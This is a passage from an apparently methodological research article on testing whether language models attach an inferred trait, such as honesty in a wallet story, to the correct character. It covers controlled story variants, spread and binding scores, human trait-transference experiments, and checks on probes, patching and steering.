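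All nine models leaked well above chance when the names differed, and four leaked more than they did when the names matched. Connecting the concept with Henry evidently did little to stop it from leaking to Michael. Much as in the wallet story, one person has a property and the text gives no relevant information about the other.

Still, an open-ended sentence about food is much easier to influence than a question about honesty. The model has to name some food, and no food is more justified than another, so even a slight association can decide which one it names. When the question is whether Tom is honest, "no evidence" is a correct answer. The leak rate also measures how often the meaning shifted, not how far, so a rate of 70% would not mean that 70% of the answers were wrong.

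A general tendency to say yes would make this route more likely, but not all models have one. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) gave five models the same questions about legal texts in several forms. The neutral form offered two descriptions, such as "valid" and "void", and the yes/no form asked whether the first one applied. In English, answers equivalent to the second description were 31% to 203% more common in the yes/no form, where they meant answering "no". There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

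Braun's counts fit a tendency to reject whatever description the question suggests better than they fit his own conclusion, that the models favour the word "no". When he asked whether they disagreed with the first description, they had to answer "yes" to reject it, and all five models rejected it more often than in the neutral form. For Llama-3.1-8B, rejections rose from 479 to 2,004. Under either explanation, these models should agree that Tom is honest less often than their answers to a neutral question would suggest. Other models may differ, since *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no".

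A few extra questions would identify this route. A model that answers yes about everyone should also answer that Peter is honest, although no Peter appears in the story. If it also answers that Tom is dishonest, or that he is brave, it probably has a general bias toward "yes". If it answers yes only about honesty, and only when the wallet sentence is present, it has detected the trait without binding it to a character. Changing the order of the characters should have little effect on the answers.

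Studies of other retrieval errors suggest that a wrong answer about Tom would usually come from the wallet story, where honesty is the only trait to choose. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) repeatedly assigned new values to categories such as visual art, then asked 54 models for the first or the latest value. Fewer than 1% of the errors were values that had not appeared in the text, and about half were values that the same category had held at another time. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* finds that models failing at a binding task usually choose a wrong candidate rather than decline to answer, even though a probe can often recover the right one.

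Chattaraj and Raj found almost no errors involving a value from another category, but this may not mean that traits rarely move between characters. A value from the wrong category, such as a harpsichord given as a style of visual art, would usually have made no sense as an answer, whereas it would make sense for Tom to be honest.

### A stereotype about the neutral character

If the story introduces Tom as a priest, a model might describe him as honest because it associates priests with honesty. A name, nationality or age could have the same effect, and a negative stereotype could lead a model to describe him as dishonest.

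Trinley and colleagues' results suggest how this might happen. The same attention heads seem to retrieve both the pronoun a text uses for a technician and the pronoun the model associates with technicians. If traits work in a similar way, then when the story gives Tom no trait, the model might retrieve the one it associates with his role. Feng and colleagues' propositional probes were also slightly biased towards gender stereotypes.

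A person's surroundings can also trigger a stereotype. Chen and colleagues asked models to guess a person's gender from one sentence containing a stereotypically male or female concept, such as a hardware store or a cosmetics store. In the *direct* condition, the person engaged with the concept, for example by shopping at the store. In the *indirect* condition, the person was only near it, as in one sentence where someone waits for a bus in front of the store, much like Tom.

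In the indirect condition, concepts associated with women raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Averaged over all concepts, the shift towards the stereotype was 73% as large as in the direct condition. The researchers also measured how the concept changed the probabilities of words such as "she" and "he" directly after the sentence, before any question about gender. In the four base models they could test this way, the indirect shift averaged 81% of the direct one, ranging from 63% to 92%.

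These models inferred a person's gender when the text neither stated it nor gave good evidence for it. The experiment resembles the question about Tom in this way, but gender is not a character trait, most of the texts mentioned only one person, and the prompt asked for the *likely* gender, which encourages guessing. The result is still a reason to choose a neutral character's details carefully, because a model may not treat Tom as neutral if he waits outside a church or a prison.

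A stereotype should affect the answer about Tom even without the wallet sentence, so its effect does not count as spread. The answer should also change with Tom's name, role or surroundings. In a mixed case, the wallet sentence could make honesty more salient and the stereotype could then make "yes" the more likely answer, so the error would appear only when both were present.

### Irrelevant text and the answer about Mara

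Tom's sentence might also interfere with the answer about Mara, since irrelevant text can make a model less accurate. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *The Intrusion Pathway*. Putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the model's logit for "Berlin" (its score before conversion to a probability) by 1.1. A longer sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3.

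The obvious explanation would be that the model copies "computers" and that this pushes "Berlin" aside. Some copying does happen, but it does not account for most of the loss. Kukreja and colleagues identified *intrusion heads*, attention heads that attend to the irrelevant text and at the same time contribute less to the correct answer. They split the output $o_h$ of each head into a part $P_h$ from the irrelevant text and a part $U_h$ from everything else:

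$$o_h = P_h + U_h$$

$P_h$ promoted words related to computers but on average hardly affected "Berlin". Most of the lost support came from $U_h$, which drew less information from the question.

The researchers then stopped these heads from attending to the irrelevant text when producing the answer. The blocked attention moved to the remaining tokens. If $a_h$ is the share of attention that had gone to the irrelevant text, the output becomes

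$$o_h^{\text{masked}} = \frac{U_h}{1 - a_h}$$

For a head that had spent 20% of its attention there, this removes $P_h$ and makes $U_h$ 1.25 times as strong.

Irrelevant text lowered models' accuracy on four tasks, which covered arithmetic problems, questions about Wikipedia passages and medical questions. Masking about ten attention heads, roughly 1% of the total, restored 57% of the lost accuracy. Masking 20 heads, including some that also retrieve useful information, restored only about 30%. Replacing the entire residual stream at the last token with one from a run without the irrelevant text restored 97.6%. This shows that nearly all the damage can be reversed at that one position, though the method isn't a practical remedy because it needs the clean run. The four models tested were base models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, so larger or further-trained models may behave differently.

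Tom's sentence only partly fits Kukreja and colleagues' definition of irrelevant context, which is a statement from an unrelated domain that shares no entity, relation or topic with the question. For "Is Mara honest?", Tom's sentence gives no evidence and suggests no competing answer, but it belongs to the same story and describes another person's behaviour. The difference may not matter much, because the effect persisted when the added sentence was a different fact about the same country. If Tom's sentence did interfere in this way, the model would assign a lower probability to Mara being honest, which would be a missed inference rather than a spread. For "Who is honest?", copying could also make the model more likely to answer "Tom" because the name appears in the text, making a swap more likely.

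When the question is about Tom, the sentence about Mara is the additional text. It is closer to what Kukreja and colleagues call *related* context, which gives the same kind of fact about a different entity. In their example, "The capital of France is Paris" raised the logit of "Berlin" by 1.8. A related sentence can serve as an example of how to answer, which helps when the question has an answer of the same kind. The text gives Tom no trait, so the example of Mara could make the model more likely to give him one.

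## Building a test with one trait-bearing and one neutral character

Different causes of a wrong answer about Tom would produce errors in different versions of the wallet story, so a test needs versions that differ in controlled ways. It also needs many stories, because a result from one story may depend on its particular words. Most of the parts for such a test already exist in psychology experiments on trait inference and in recent benchmarks for language and vision models.

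### Writing the behaviour

The first sentence has to imply that Mara is honest without mentioning honesty. Jaipersaud, Zhu and colleagues (2024) set out rules for this in *Show, Don’t Tell*, when they had language models write 2,000 short stories about characters who differed in intellect, appearance and power. The stories had to convey these qualities through actions, decisions and interactions, without words that describe them directly, such as "clever" or "powerful". The characters had gender-neutral names, and the stories could not reveal their race, religion or social class. The researchers wanted to measure bias, but the same restrictions help keep stereotypes out of a binding test. The researchers then removed stories that failed human or automated checks.

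For the wallet story, the banned words would include "honest", "truthful" and "trustworthy", and also verdicts such as "did the right thing".

The next step is to check whether people draw the inference. In Zhang and Wang's *The Primacy-of-Warmth Effect on Spontaneous Trait Inferences* (2018), 32 people rated from 1 to 7 how strongly each of 12 sentences implied a particular trait. Every sentence scored above 5.90. The sentences referred to the person as "X" so that a name could not influence the ratings.

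But a rating question suggests the trait to the reader. For *When does the forgetting of trait-implying behaviors affect subsequent person impressions?*, Hupbach and Olcaysoy Okten (2026) instead had 41 students read 48 behaviours and type whatever trait came to mind. They kept 24 behaviours, for which agreement on the trait word ranged from 34% to 90%. At the low end, about two thirds of the students had typed something else, so a model that misses such a trait may be no worse than an ordinary reader. It would be safer to keep only behaviours that most people describe with the same word or a close synonym, then use ratings to make the traits about equally strong.

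The test should also cover negative traits, for instance with a version where Mara keeps the cash. A model biased toward judging unfamiliar characters favorably will answer "yes" too often when asked whether Tom is honest, and too rarely when asked whether he is dishonest.

### Writing and checking the neutral description

"Tom waited for the bus" has five words, while Mara's sentence has thirteen. If a model attributed honesty only to Mara, this might be partly because the story tells it so little about Tom. A closer match would be:

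> Tom caught a bus and sat upstairs with the rain still falling outside.

This sentence also has thirteen words, and like Mara's it describes two actions and ends with a concrete detail.

The more detail a neutral description includes, the more likely it is to suggest a trait by accident. If Tom offered someone his seat, readers might think he is honest just because he seems nice. If he saw the wallet and walked past it, that would also be evidence about his character. A neutral description should therefore avoid temptations and people Tom could help or harm.

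Raters should see each description alone, because the wallet sentence could change their opinion of Tom. They should also rate a person about whom they know nothing, since people may consider a stranger fairly honest by default. If, say, such a stranger averaged 4.2 out of 7 for honesty, a bus sentence that scored 4.3 would be acceptable, but one that had Tom give up his seat and scored 5.4 would not. The researchers should decide in advance how large a shift they will accept, and use enough raters to rule out a larger one. The lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't show that the shift is small, because with five raters even a large shift might not be significant.

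An unchanged average can also hide disagreement. Allein, Truşcă and Moens (2023), in *Interpretation modeling*, studied 2,018 sentences from an online debating forum. An initial round of annotation had found that the writer of each sentence implied a character trait of somebody mentioned in it. At least five annotators then judged each sentence again, considering each person mentioned separately. All of them found an implied trait in only 291 sentences (14%). When annotators did find one, they often disagreed about whether it was good or bad (Krippendorff's α = 0.354, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Bus journeys should be less contentious than political opinions, but a description could still make Tom seem honest to some readers and dishonest to others without moving the average, so researchers should also check the individual ratings.

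Language models can do some of the rating. Jaipersaud and colleagues used GPT and Claude models to write their stories and Gemini to classify the characters, because models tend to favour text they have written themselves. It makes sense to use different models for writing and rating here too. The model being tested should also rate every description. If it rates Tom as honest from the bus sentence alone, its "yes" in the full story is not evidence of spread, even if human raters find that sentence neutral.

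### Exchanging names and order

Even with well-matched sentences, a model might prefer one name or the character mentioned first. Four versions of each story are enough to separate these preferences from binding:

| Version | First sentence | Second sentence | Trait-bearing character |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mara and the wallet | Tom and the bus | Mara |
| 2 | Tom and the wallet | Mara and the bus | Tom |
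| 3 | Tom and the bus | Mara and the wallet | Mara |
| 4 | Mara and the bus | Tom and the wallet | Tom |

A model that always attributes honesty to the first character is right only in versions 1 and 2, and one that always attributes it to Mara is right only in versions 1 and 3. Both are right half the time, the same as guessing.

Psychologists make similar swaps, though not always complete ones. Ramos and colleagues varied which names belonged to the people who acted and which to the people who only talked about a friend. Hupbach and Olcaysoy Okten also used four versions, but they always paired each face with the same behaviour. If a kind-looking face happened to appear with a kind deed, the face could have helped participants remember the trait.

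Researchers should report the four versions separately as well as together. A model that matches the first trait with the first character would make mistakes only in versions 3 and 4, and an average would hide this pattern.

Sentence order also provides a strict control. In versions 3 and 4, the neutral description comes first, so the causal mask keeps its activations the same whether or not the wallet sentence follows, apart from tiny numerical differences. If a probe detects honesty in those activations, the trait-bearing character cannot be the source. The control works only if the question comes after the story, since an opening instruction to look for honest people could affect the activations on the neutral character's tokens.

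Comparing the model's answers in the two orders also helps locate the error. If the error is equally common in both orders, tokens after the neutral description are enough to produce it. If it occurs only when the neutral character comes second, the trait may have reached the tokens of that character's description. That result alone would not prove this, because changing the order also changes which character is closer to the question.

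### Asking about each character

The test needs separate questions for each character, "Is Mara honest?" and "Is Tom honest?", with "yes", "no" and "the story gives no evidence" as possible answers. If the only question is "Who is honest, Mara or Tom?", a model can get a perfect score while attributing the trait to both characters.

Each question should go in a separate prompt with its own copy of the story, so that the model's answer about Mara can't affect its answer about Tom. The order of the three options should also vary, in case the model tends to pick the option in a particular position.

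A useful further question is who handed in the wallet. If the model gets this wrong, it has failed to track the event. If it correctly answers Mara but finds no evidence that she is honest, it has failed to infer the trait.

### Attribution, spread and binding scores

A raw count of "yes" answers mixes the effect of the wallet with everything else that makes a model call someone honest. To separate them, researchers can replace Mara's wallet sentence with a second neutral sentence of the same length and leave Tom's sentence alone. The share of "yes" answers in this version is the *baseline*. Let $p$ be the share in the wallet story and $b$ the baseline, with "Mara" standing for whoever hands in the wallet and "Tom" for the neutral character:

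$$\text{attribution} = p_{\text{Mara}} - b_{\text{Mara}}$$

$$\text{spread} = p_{\text{Tom}} - b_{\text{Tom}}$$

$$\text{binding} = \text{attribution} - \text{spread}$$

In the invented results below, both baselines are 0.20:

| Model's behaviour | "Yes" for Mara | "Yes" for Tom | Attribution | Spread | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly correct, some spread | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
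| Detects the trait only | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Infers nothing | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swaps the characters | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.70 | −0.70 |

In the first row, 35% of the answers call Tom honest, but 20% would have done so without the wallet. Only the remaining 15 percentage points count as spread.

The binding score should always appear with the other two scores, because a binding score of zero could mean either that the model gives the trait to both characters or that it doesn't infer it at all. A high score can also be misleading. If Mara's good deed made the model *less* likely to call Tom honest, the spread score would be negative, and subtracting it would raise the binding score. This would reward a mistake, since Mara's behaviour isn't evidence about Tom's honesty.

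All three scores are averages, so they can also hide what happens in individual stories. Suppose one model calls both characters honest in 50 stories and neither in another 50, while a second model calls only Mara honest in 50 and only Tom in the other 50. Both models answer "yes" half the time about each character, so their scores are identical. The first model fails to distinguish the characters, while the second treats them differently but swaps them half the time. Counting how many stories produce each pair of answers shows the difference.

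### How many trials are enough

On a question with two possible answers, a model that guesses will rarely score exactly 50%. With 200 independent trials, about 95% of its scores will fall within

$$0.5 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} \approx 0.5 \pm 0.07$$

A result between about 43% and 57% is therefore compatible with guessing. With 800 trials, the range narrows to between 46.5% and 53.5%.

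The binding score combines four percentages, so it is less certain than a single percentage. If each percentage in the first row of invented results came from 200 independent answers, the binding score of 0.55 would have a margin of error of about 0.11.

In practice, the answers won't be independent. Two hundred trials made from ten behaviours and twenty pairs of names still test only ten behaviours. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *InstaBind-Lite*, whose benchmark for models that answer questions about pictures had 9,580 questions but only 524 images. To estimate the uncertainty, they drew 1,000 random samples of whole images, keeping each image's questions together, and recalculated the results for each sample. For a binding test, the unit to sample would be a behaviour with all its versions and questions.

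### The human version of the test

Psychologists have compared traits across people in this way for more than two decades. Todorov and Uleman (2002), in *Spontaneous trait inferences are bound to actors' faces*, used a *false-recognition test*, which Ramos and colleagues later adapted for names. In this test, participants who have silently inferred a trait may misremember the trait word as part of the sentence they read.

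Zhang and Wang's second experiment shows how the comparison works. They showed 80 students 24 faces, each with one sentence. Twelve sentences implied a trait, and the other twelve contained the trait word so that "yes" would sometimes be right. In the test, each face from the first twelve appeared once with the trait its own sentence had implied and once with a trait implied about someone else. The table shows how often students wrongly remembered reading the word:

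| Implied trait | Face of the person who acted | Another person's face | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive warmth, such as "helpful" | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Negative warmth, such as "selfish" | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Positive competence, such as "clever" | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Negative competence, such as "clumsy" | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 |

(The second difference is 0.37 rather than 0.36 because of rounding.)

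The last column is similar to a binding score. If students had remembered only that "selfish" came up, but not whose trait it was, the first two columns would be equal. The difference was positive for all four kinds of trait, but three times as large for negative warmth as for negative competence. A test that used only honesty could therefore misrepresent how well a model binds traits in general.

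Todorov and Uleman's 2002 experiments also compared the implied trait with an unrelated trait shown with the same face. Participants falsely recognised the implied trait more often, so they had not merely formed a good or bad impression of the person. A test for language models can make the same comparison by asking whether Mara is brave or clever. If the wallet story raises the scores for these traits as much as for "honest", the model is probably rating her favourably in general.

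Zhang and Wang's experiment had no neutral person because every face was paired with a behaviour. The two-face experiments that Todorov and Uleman published in 2004 are closer to the wallet story because only one of the two people was described by a sentence. The link between the trait and the actor's face survived a week's delay. It also appeared when participants paid equal attention to both faces, so it was not simply a result of looking longer at the actor. Binding also seems to take people little effort. In *The efficiency of binding spontaneous trait inferences to actors' faces*, Todorov and Uleman found it even when participants saw each face and sentence for two seconds, or processed the information only superficially.

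### When a trait transfers to a bystander

People sometimes make an error similar to spread. If Mary mentions that her friend John returned a wallet, listeners may associate honesty with Mary as well as John. Psychologists call this *spontaneous trait transference*. It doesn't require listeners to believe anything about Mary's character. Ramos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Brown and Bassili in which traits became associated with pictures of objects, including a banana.

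In Goren and Todorov's experiments, participants did not transfer traits to an irrelevant person when they also saw the actor, even when the design ensured that they paid attention to the irrelevant face. Separating the faces from the sentences on the screen also eliminated transference, but participants still inferred traits about the actors. Goren and Todorov conclude that when the relevant person is present, traits attach only to that person.

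The wallet story names Mara, so if language models behaved like these participants, they should hardly ever attribute her honesty to Tom. A version with an unnamed actor would test the comparison:

> Somebody found a wallet and handed it in with the cash still inside. Tom caught a bus and sat upstairs with the rain still falling outside.

If the trait spread to Tom more when "somebody" replaced "Mara", naming the character who has the trait would seem to reduce the error. In another version, Tom could tell a friend what Mara did, which would be closer to the original transference experiments.

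Ramos and colleagues give a different explanation for finding no transference with names. They argue that transference depends on seeing the other person, and that a name is not visually prominent enough. But their example of a critical sentence also names the friend who performed the behaviour, so the actor's name could have had the same effect as the actor's face in Goren and Todorov's experiments.

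Psychologists disagree about whether correct inference and transference involve different processes. *You are cruel even if he did it* (Orghian, Ramos and Garcia-Marques, 2018) reports that the behaviour activates the trait similarly in both cases. In *Interfering with inferential, but not associative, processes underlying spontaneous trait inference*, asking participants whether a speaker was lying weakened inferences about people who described their own behaviour but had no effect on transference to people who described someone else's, which suggests that the two processes differ. *A Connectionist Model of Spontaneous Trait Inference and Spontaneous Trait Transference* (Orghian, Garcia-Marques and colleagues, 2015) argues that a single associative process can explain the evidence. The same uncertainty applies to language models, because a spread score can show that a model gave Tom the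 trait but not whether it did so by the process it uses for Mara.

The false-recognition test is a poor fit for language models. Hupbach and Olcaysoy Okten point out that people who remember a sentence well can reject the trait word even if they inferred the trait, because they know the word wasn't there. A language model could do the same, since it usually still has the whole text available when it answers. Hupbach and Olcaysoy Okten instead had 119 participants later learn a trait word for each face, and the participants recalled more words that fitted the earlier behaviour than words that contradicted it. With a language model, it is simpler to ask directly about each character. There is some evidence that direct questions and false recognition are related measures, since Todorov and Uleman found in 2002 that people's explicit judgments predicted which traits they would falsely recognise.

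Human scores depend heavily on the method, so they are not a target for models to match. Bott and colleagues found larger effects in tests of long-term memory than in tests of working memory.

### Classifying wrong answers

A model can answer an open question, such as "What is Tom like?", wrongly in several ways. For example, in their stories, Jaipersaud and colleagues label a character "neutral" on intellect, appearance or power when the text gives too little information, so a highly intelligent character can appear beside one whose intellect is unknown. If a model then classifies the second character as highly intelligent, an accuracy score counts the mistake but doesn't show what caused it.

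Xu and colleagues designed their benchmark to identify the source. Each picture contains three to six objects of the same kind, such as cars, with distinguishable colours. When a model gives the wrong colour for one car, the researchers check whether another car in the group has that colour. If so, they count the answer as *misbinding*. If no car in the group has it, they count it as an *out-of-set* answer, meaning that the model has probably invented the colour. They classify wrong positions in the same way. Three of their seven models show why the distinction matters:

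| Model | Correct | Matches another object | Matches no object in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 81.5% | 9.3% | 7.5% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 80.1% | 5.8% | 9.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.4% | 34.0% | 7.9% |

Qwen3-VL-Plus is slightly more accurate than Gemini-3.5-Flash, but it gives another object's colour or position considerably more often. LLaVA-1.5-7B invents answers about as often as Qwen3-VL-Plus, so its much lower accuracy comes almost entirely from answers that match the wrong object.

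In all seven models, 77% to 85% of the misbinding errors matched an object directly next to the right one. Because most groups contained only three objects, choosing another object in the group at random would have matched a neighbour about 60% of the time. The models still favour neighbours, but the preference is weaker than it first appears. Researchers who add more characters to the wallet story should calculate this baseline before concluding that traits leak mainly to adjacent characters.

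A matching answer does not prove copying either. Xu and colleagues also cropped the pictures to show little more than the target object, and asked about its colour. LLaVA-1.5-7B's misbinding rate fell from 34.3% to 15.2%, which suggests that the other objects had been causing many of its errors. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate only fell from 14.6% to 12.7%, and Gemini-3.5-Flash's rose from 7.2% to 9.0%. Some crops still contained parts of neighbouring objects, and cropping changed the question as well as the picture. Even so, many answers that matched another object were probably ordinary colour mistakes that matched by chance. For the wallet story, the equivalent of cropping is the baseline version, which removes the evidence of honesty. If the model calls Tom "honest" equally often there, it did not get the trait from Mara.

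Every object in InstaBind-Lite has a colour, so the benchmark has no equivalent of a neutral character. With a few changes, its categories can still classify the answers to "What is Tom like?":

| Answer about Tom | Classification |
|---|---|
| The story gives no evidence about his character | Correct |
| He is honest | Matches Mara's trait; counts as spread only to the extent that the wallet makes it more common |
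| He is brave | Invented, since neither description supports it |
| He is honest because he returned the wallet | The model has attributed Mara's action to him |

Testing a second trait makes copying easier to recognise. In another story, Mara might pull a child out of a river while Tom catches the same bus. If the answers about Tom change from "honest" to "brave", they depend on Mara's behaviour. If the model calls him "honest" in both stories, it is more likely to be relying on his name, his description or a general tendency to describe strangers as honest.

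A person or a program also has to sort open answers into categories. Xu and colleagues checked their program against human judgment on 200 answers, deliberately including correct answers and several types of error. The two agreed every time, though the error rate could still be as high as about 2%. A similar check on answers about Tom should include replies such as "he seems decent", because it isn't obvious whether that means the model considers him honest.

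## Checking that an internal measurement shows binding

Suppose a probe detects honesty at the full stop after "Tom waited for the bus." There are three possible explanations. The model may have wrongly attributed honesty to Tom, or it may have correctly recorded that the character before him is honest. The probe may also respond to records about either the current or the previous character, because its training never separated the two.

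### Separating the three explanations

A probe can merge the two kinds of record if researchers label its training data carelessly. Suppose they label every full stop "honest" once an honest character has appeared. Both full stops in the wallet story then count as examples of honesty, although the model may encode it differently at each. Let $c$ be the direction for "the current character is honest" and $p$ the direction for "the previous character is honest". If the two are at right angles and have length 1, the relevant part of an activation is

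$$h = x_c\,c + x_p\,p$$

where $x_c$ and $x_p$ are the strengths of the two records. Training on these labels favours a probe with the weights $c + p$, which gives the score

$$(c + p)\cdot h = x_c + x_p$$

In a model that binds correctly, $x_c = 1$ and $x_p = 0$ at Mara's full stop, while $x_c = 0$ and $x_p = 1$ at Tom's. The score is 1 at both, so the probe detects honesty each time.

Bogdan and Lindsey's probe had a related limitation when it had only one slot. The router had no other slot to choose, so the probe made the same prediction for every character at a given full stop. It could not be right about both Alice and Bob unless they had the same trait.

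The solution is to train a new probe to predict only the trait of the character the text is currently describing. The training stories need every combination of honest and neutral neighbours, so that the previous character's trait gives no clue to the current one's. Two readings then separate the explanations:

| Explanation | Original probe at Mara's full stop | New probe at Tom's full stop |
|---|---|---|
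| The trait has spread to Tom | Honest | Honest |
| The original probe detects only the previous character's trait | No evidence | No evidence |
| The original probe merges both kinds of record | Honest | No evidence |

Mara comes first, so there is no previous character to detect at her full stop. If the new probe detects honesty at Tom's full stop, that is evidence of spread, whatever the original probe was measuring.

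The same confusion can arise with sparse autoencoder features, which researchers usually label by looking at the text where they are most active. Bogdan and Lindsey point out that this can mislabel a feature that encodes the previous character's trait, because the text where it is active describes somebody else.

### Checking what the probe has learned

Even with the right labels, a probe can score well without learning anything general about honesty. Each full stop is a separate example. If researchers divide the examples at random, full stops from the same story end up in both the training and the test data, and the probe can do well by recognising the story. Bogdan and Lindsey therefore split their data by prompt, training on 80% of the prompts and testing on the other 20%, so that all 32 full stops from a prompt were on the same side of the split.

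However, their prompts seem to draw on a shared pool of descriptions, so the character who is bad at poker could appear in both training and test prompts. A probe could then learn which trait goes with the sentence about poker. Holding out whole descriptions prevents this. For the wallet story, the training data should contain nobody who finds a wallet, and preferably no lost property.

Testing on held-out names helps rule out a probe that relies on the names themselves. If Mara was honest in most of the training stories, the probe could learn to associate honesty with her name. It would then label her correctly in the wallet story without using the fact that she handed in the wallet, and it would fail when Tom handed it in.

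Researchers can check for unexpected leaks with *shuffled labels*. They shuffle the trait labels across stories, retrain the probe, and test it on new stories with shuffled labels. They need new stories because an activation contains thousands of numbers, so a linear probe can fit a few hundred training examples perfectly even if their labels are random. With 15 equally common traits, the probe should be right about 6.7% of the time on the new stories. A clearly higher score would mean that information about the labels is leaking from the training data into the test data.

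A stricter version keeps each story's traits and shuffles only their owners. The probe can still learn which traits occur in a story, but not which character has which trait. If a list gives eight characters eight different traits, it should be right about one time in eight. The gap between its score and that of a probe trained on the correct labels is evidence of binding. This gap corresponds to the information that Huang and colleagues isolate by subtracting what features alone explain.

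### Changing only the character in the question

Researchers can also keep the story the same and change only the name in the question, from "Is Mara honest?" to "Is Tom honest?" The activations on the story tokens stay the same because of the causal mask. At the end of the question, the reading from a probe that tracks the trait of the character named in the question should change from "honest" to "no evidence". A probe that detects only that honesty came up will give the same reading both times.

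*Legible Failures*, a September 2026 preprint by Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari of the company Efficient Computation, used this control to study wrong answers. Each text lists eight entities with a task for each, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one entity's task. Every text has new entity-task pairs, so a model could not answer from general knowledge. The tasks are stated rather than inferred, and no entity is neutral.

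The experiments covered 16 open models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. Each run split 600 texts equally into a set for training probes, a set for choosing the best layer, and a set for testing. Choosing the layer and testing it on separate texts matters because a model has dozens of layers, and one may do well on a particular set of texts by luck.

The probe predicted the correct task from the activation at the last token of the question. On texts where the model had answered wrongly, the probe was right about 32% of the time, while picking one of the eight listed tasks at random would be right 12.5% of the time. The difference was 19.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.1 to 29.6. This average covers 14 models, because the other two made too few mistakes to measure.

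The probe recovered the right task in 65% of OPT-1.3B's errors but only 8% of Pythia-410M's, which is below the baseline. On average, it failed in about two thirds of errors, so in most errors the model may have had no usable record of the answer.

When the researchers changed only the entity in the question, the probe's prediction followed the change. Its accuracy was 0.371 above the baseline, and it beat the baseline in 15 of the 16 models. As a control, the researchers also tested four models on lists of four entities. In these models, the probe predicted the new entity's task 73% to 87% of the time and the original entity's task 10% to 13% of the time. The probe must therefore have detected more than which tasks were in the list or which came last.

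The control seems to include questions that the models answered correctly. Qwen2.5-14B answered 98% of the ordinary questions correctly, and the probe was right 98% of the time when the entity changed. The result shows that the probe's output generally changes with the question, but it is less direct evidence about the errors.

The probe's location also limits what can be concluded. By the last token of the question, a model may already have retrieved the answer, so a correct reading there shows that the right task had reached that token, but not how the model connected it with the entity while processing the list. For Tom, a probe at the end of "Is Tom honest?" could therefore complement a probe on his sentence but not replace it.

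Ravulapalli and colleagues also used disagreement between probe and model as a warning that an answer might be wrong. They scored each answer by the probe's confidence, made negative if the probe disagreed with the model. They compared warnings by the probability that a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect one. Their score beat the model's own confidence by 0.079 on this measure. Without the sign change, the probe's confidence added almost nothing (0.003), because the probe can be confidently right when the model is wrong. The signed score beat another standard warning, the uncertainty of the model's whole answer distribution, by only 0.025, and the confidence interval for that difference included zero.

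The warning also worked on entities and tasks that were not in the probe's training data. In all six models tested this way, it was still better at identifying errors than the model's own confidence. This is a useful test on held-out vocabulary, but it measures how well the score identifies errors, not how often the probe's predicted task is correct.

### Exchanging the characters by patching

A probe may detect a record that the model doesn't use to answer the question. Qwen3-32B used the prior-entity record to relate neighbouring characters but not to identify who was tall. Researchers can test whether the wallet's effect on Tom's tokens matters by removing it. They run the model on a story in which Mara also does something neutral, copy the activations from Tom's sentence into the wallet story, and ask "Is Tom honest?" If the answer changes from "yes" to "no evidence", it depended on something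 in those activations. If it stays "yes", the error probably arises elsewhere, for example when the model processes the question.

Mara's sentence needs the same number of tokens in both stories, so that Tom's tokens are in the same positions. The researchers also need to copy the activations at every layer, as Bogdan and Lindsey did. If they copied only one layer, later layers could bring back information from the wallet sentence.

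This test shows whether a record affects the answer, but not whether it encodes whose trait it is. To test that, the source and target stories should give the same trait to different characters, as in Bogdan and Lindsey's binding test.

Two of the four versions of the wallet story are suitable because the names stay in the same places while the characters swap behaviours. Researchers could copy the activations at both full stops from the version in which Tom hands in the wallet into the one in which Mara does, then ask the model two questions. The answer to "Is anyone honest?" should still be "yes". If the answer to "Who is honest?" changes from "Mara" to "Tom", the activations at the full stops contain information that the model uses to decide between the characters. If it doesn't change, the next step is to copy the activations for each whole clause.

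### Random vectors and opposite directions

Any large enough change to a model's activations can alter its answer, so researchers repeat the intervention with a random vector of the same length. If the random vector changes the answer as often as the chosen one, the direction does not matter. Feng and Steinhardt's exchange of tags passed this test, because random vectors left the answers almost unchanged.

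A random vector is a weak control because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, it is nearly at right angles to any particular direction the model uses. A vector for another trait is a better comparison. If adding the "brave" vector makes a model call Mara honest as often as adding the "honest" vector does, the effect may come from a generally favourable representation of her.

Steering in both directions controls for a different problem, that disruption may push a model towards one particular answer. Let $E(+v)$ be the change in the model's preference for "yes" over "no" when researchers add a vector $v$, and $E(-v)$ the change when they subtract it. Suppose each effect combines a part $s$ that depends on the direction and a part $n$ that comes from disruption and is the same both ways:

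$$E(+v) = s + n, \qquad E(-v) = -s + n$$

The two parts are then

$$s = \frac{E(+v) - E(-v)}{2}, \qquad n = \frac{E(+v) + E(-v)}{2}$$

If adding a vector raised the preference for "yes" by 3 and subtracting the vector raised it by 2, $s$ would be 0.5 and $n$ would be 2.5, so most of the apparent effect would be disruption.

The appendix to Bogdan and Lindsey's study gives a real example from their conflict-detection test. When they steered a character's trait on that character's own token, adding and subtracting the vector both made "yes" more likely. If they had only added the vector, they might have concluded that it had created a conflict between the characters.

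The main chart shows only the difference between the two directions. Subtracting one from the other removes disruption that is equal in both, but it can make two increases of different sizes look like an effect in the expected direction. Researchers should therefore also show the two results separately, as the appendix does. The calculation above also assumes that disruption is equal in both directions, which may not be true for large vectors.

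For the wallet story, it would help to also ask the opposite question. A vector that makes Mara seem more honest should make "yes" more likely for "Is Mara honest?" and less likely for "Is Mara dishonest?" If it makes "yes" more likely for both, it has probably just made the model more inclined to agree.

### Steering towards the probe's answer

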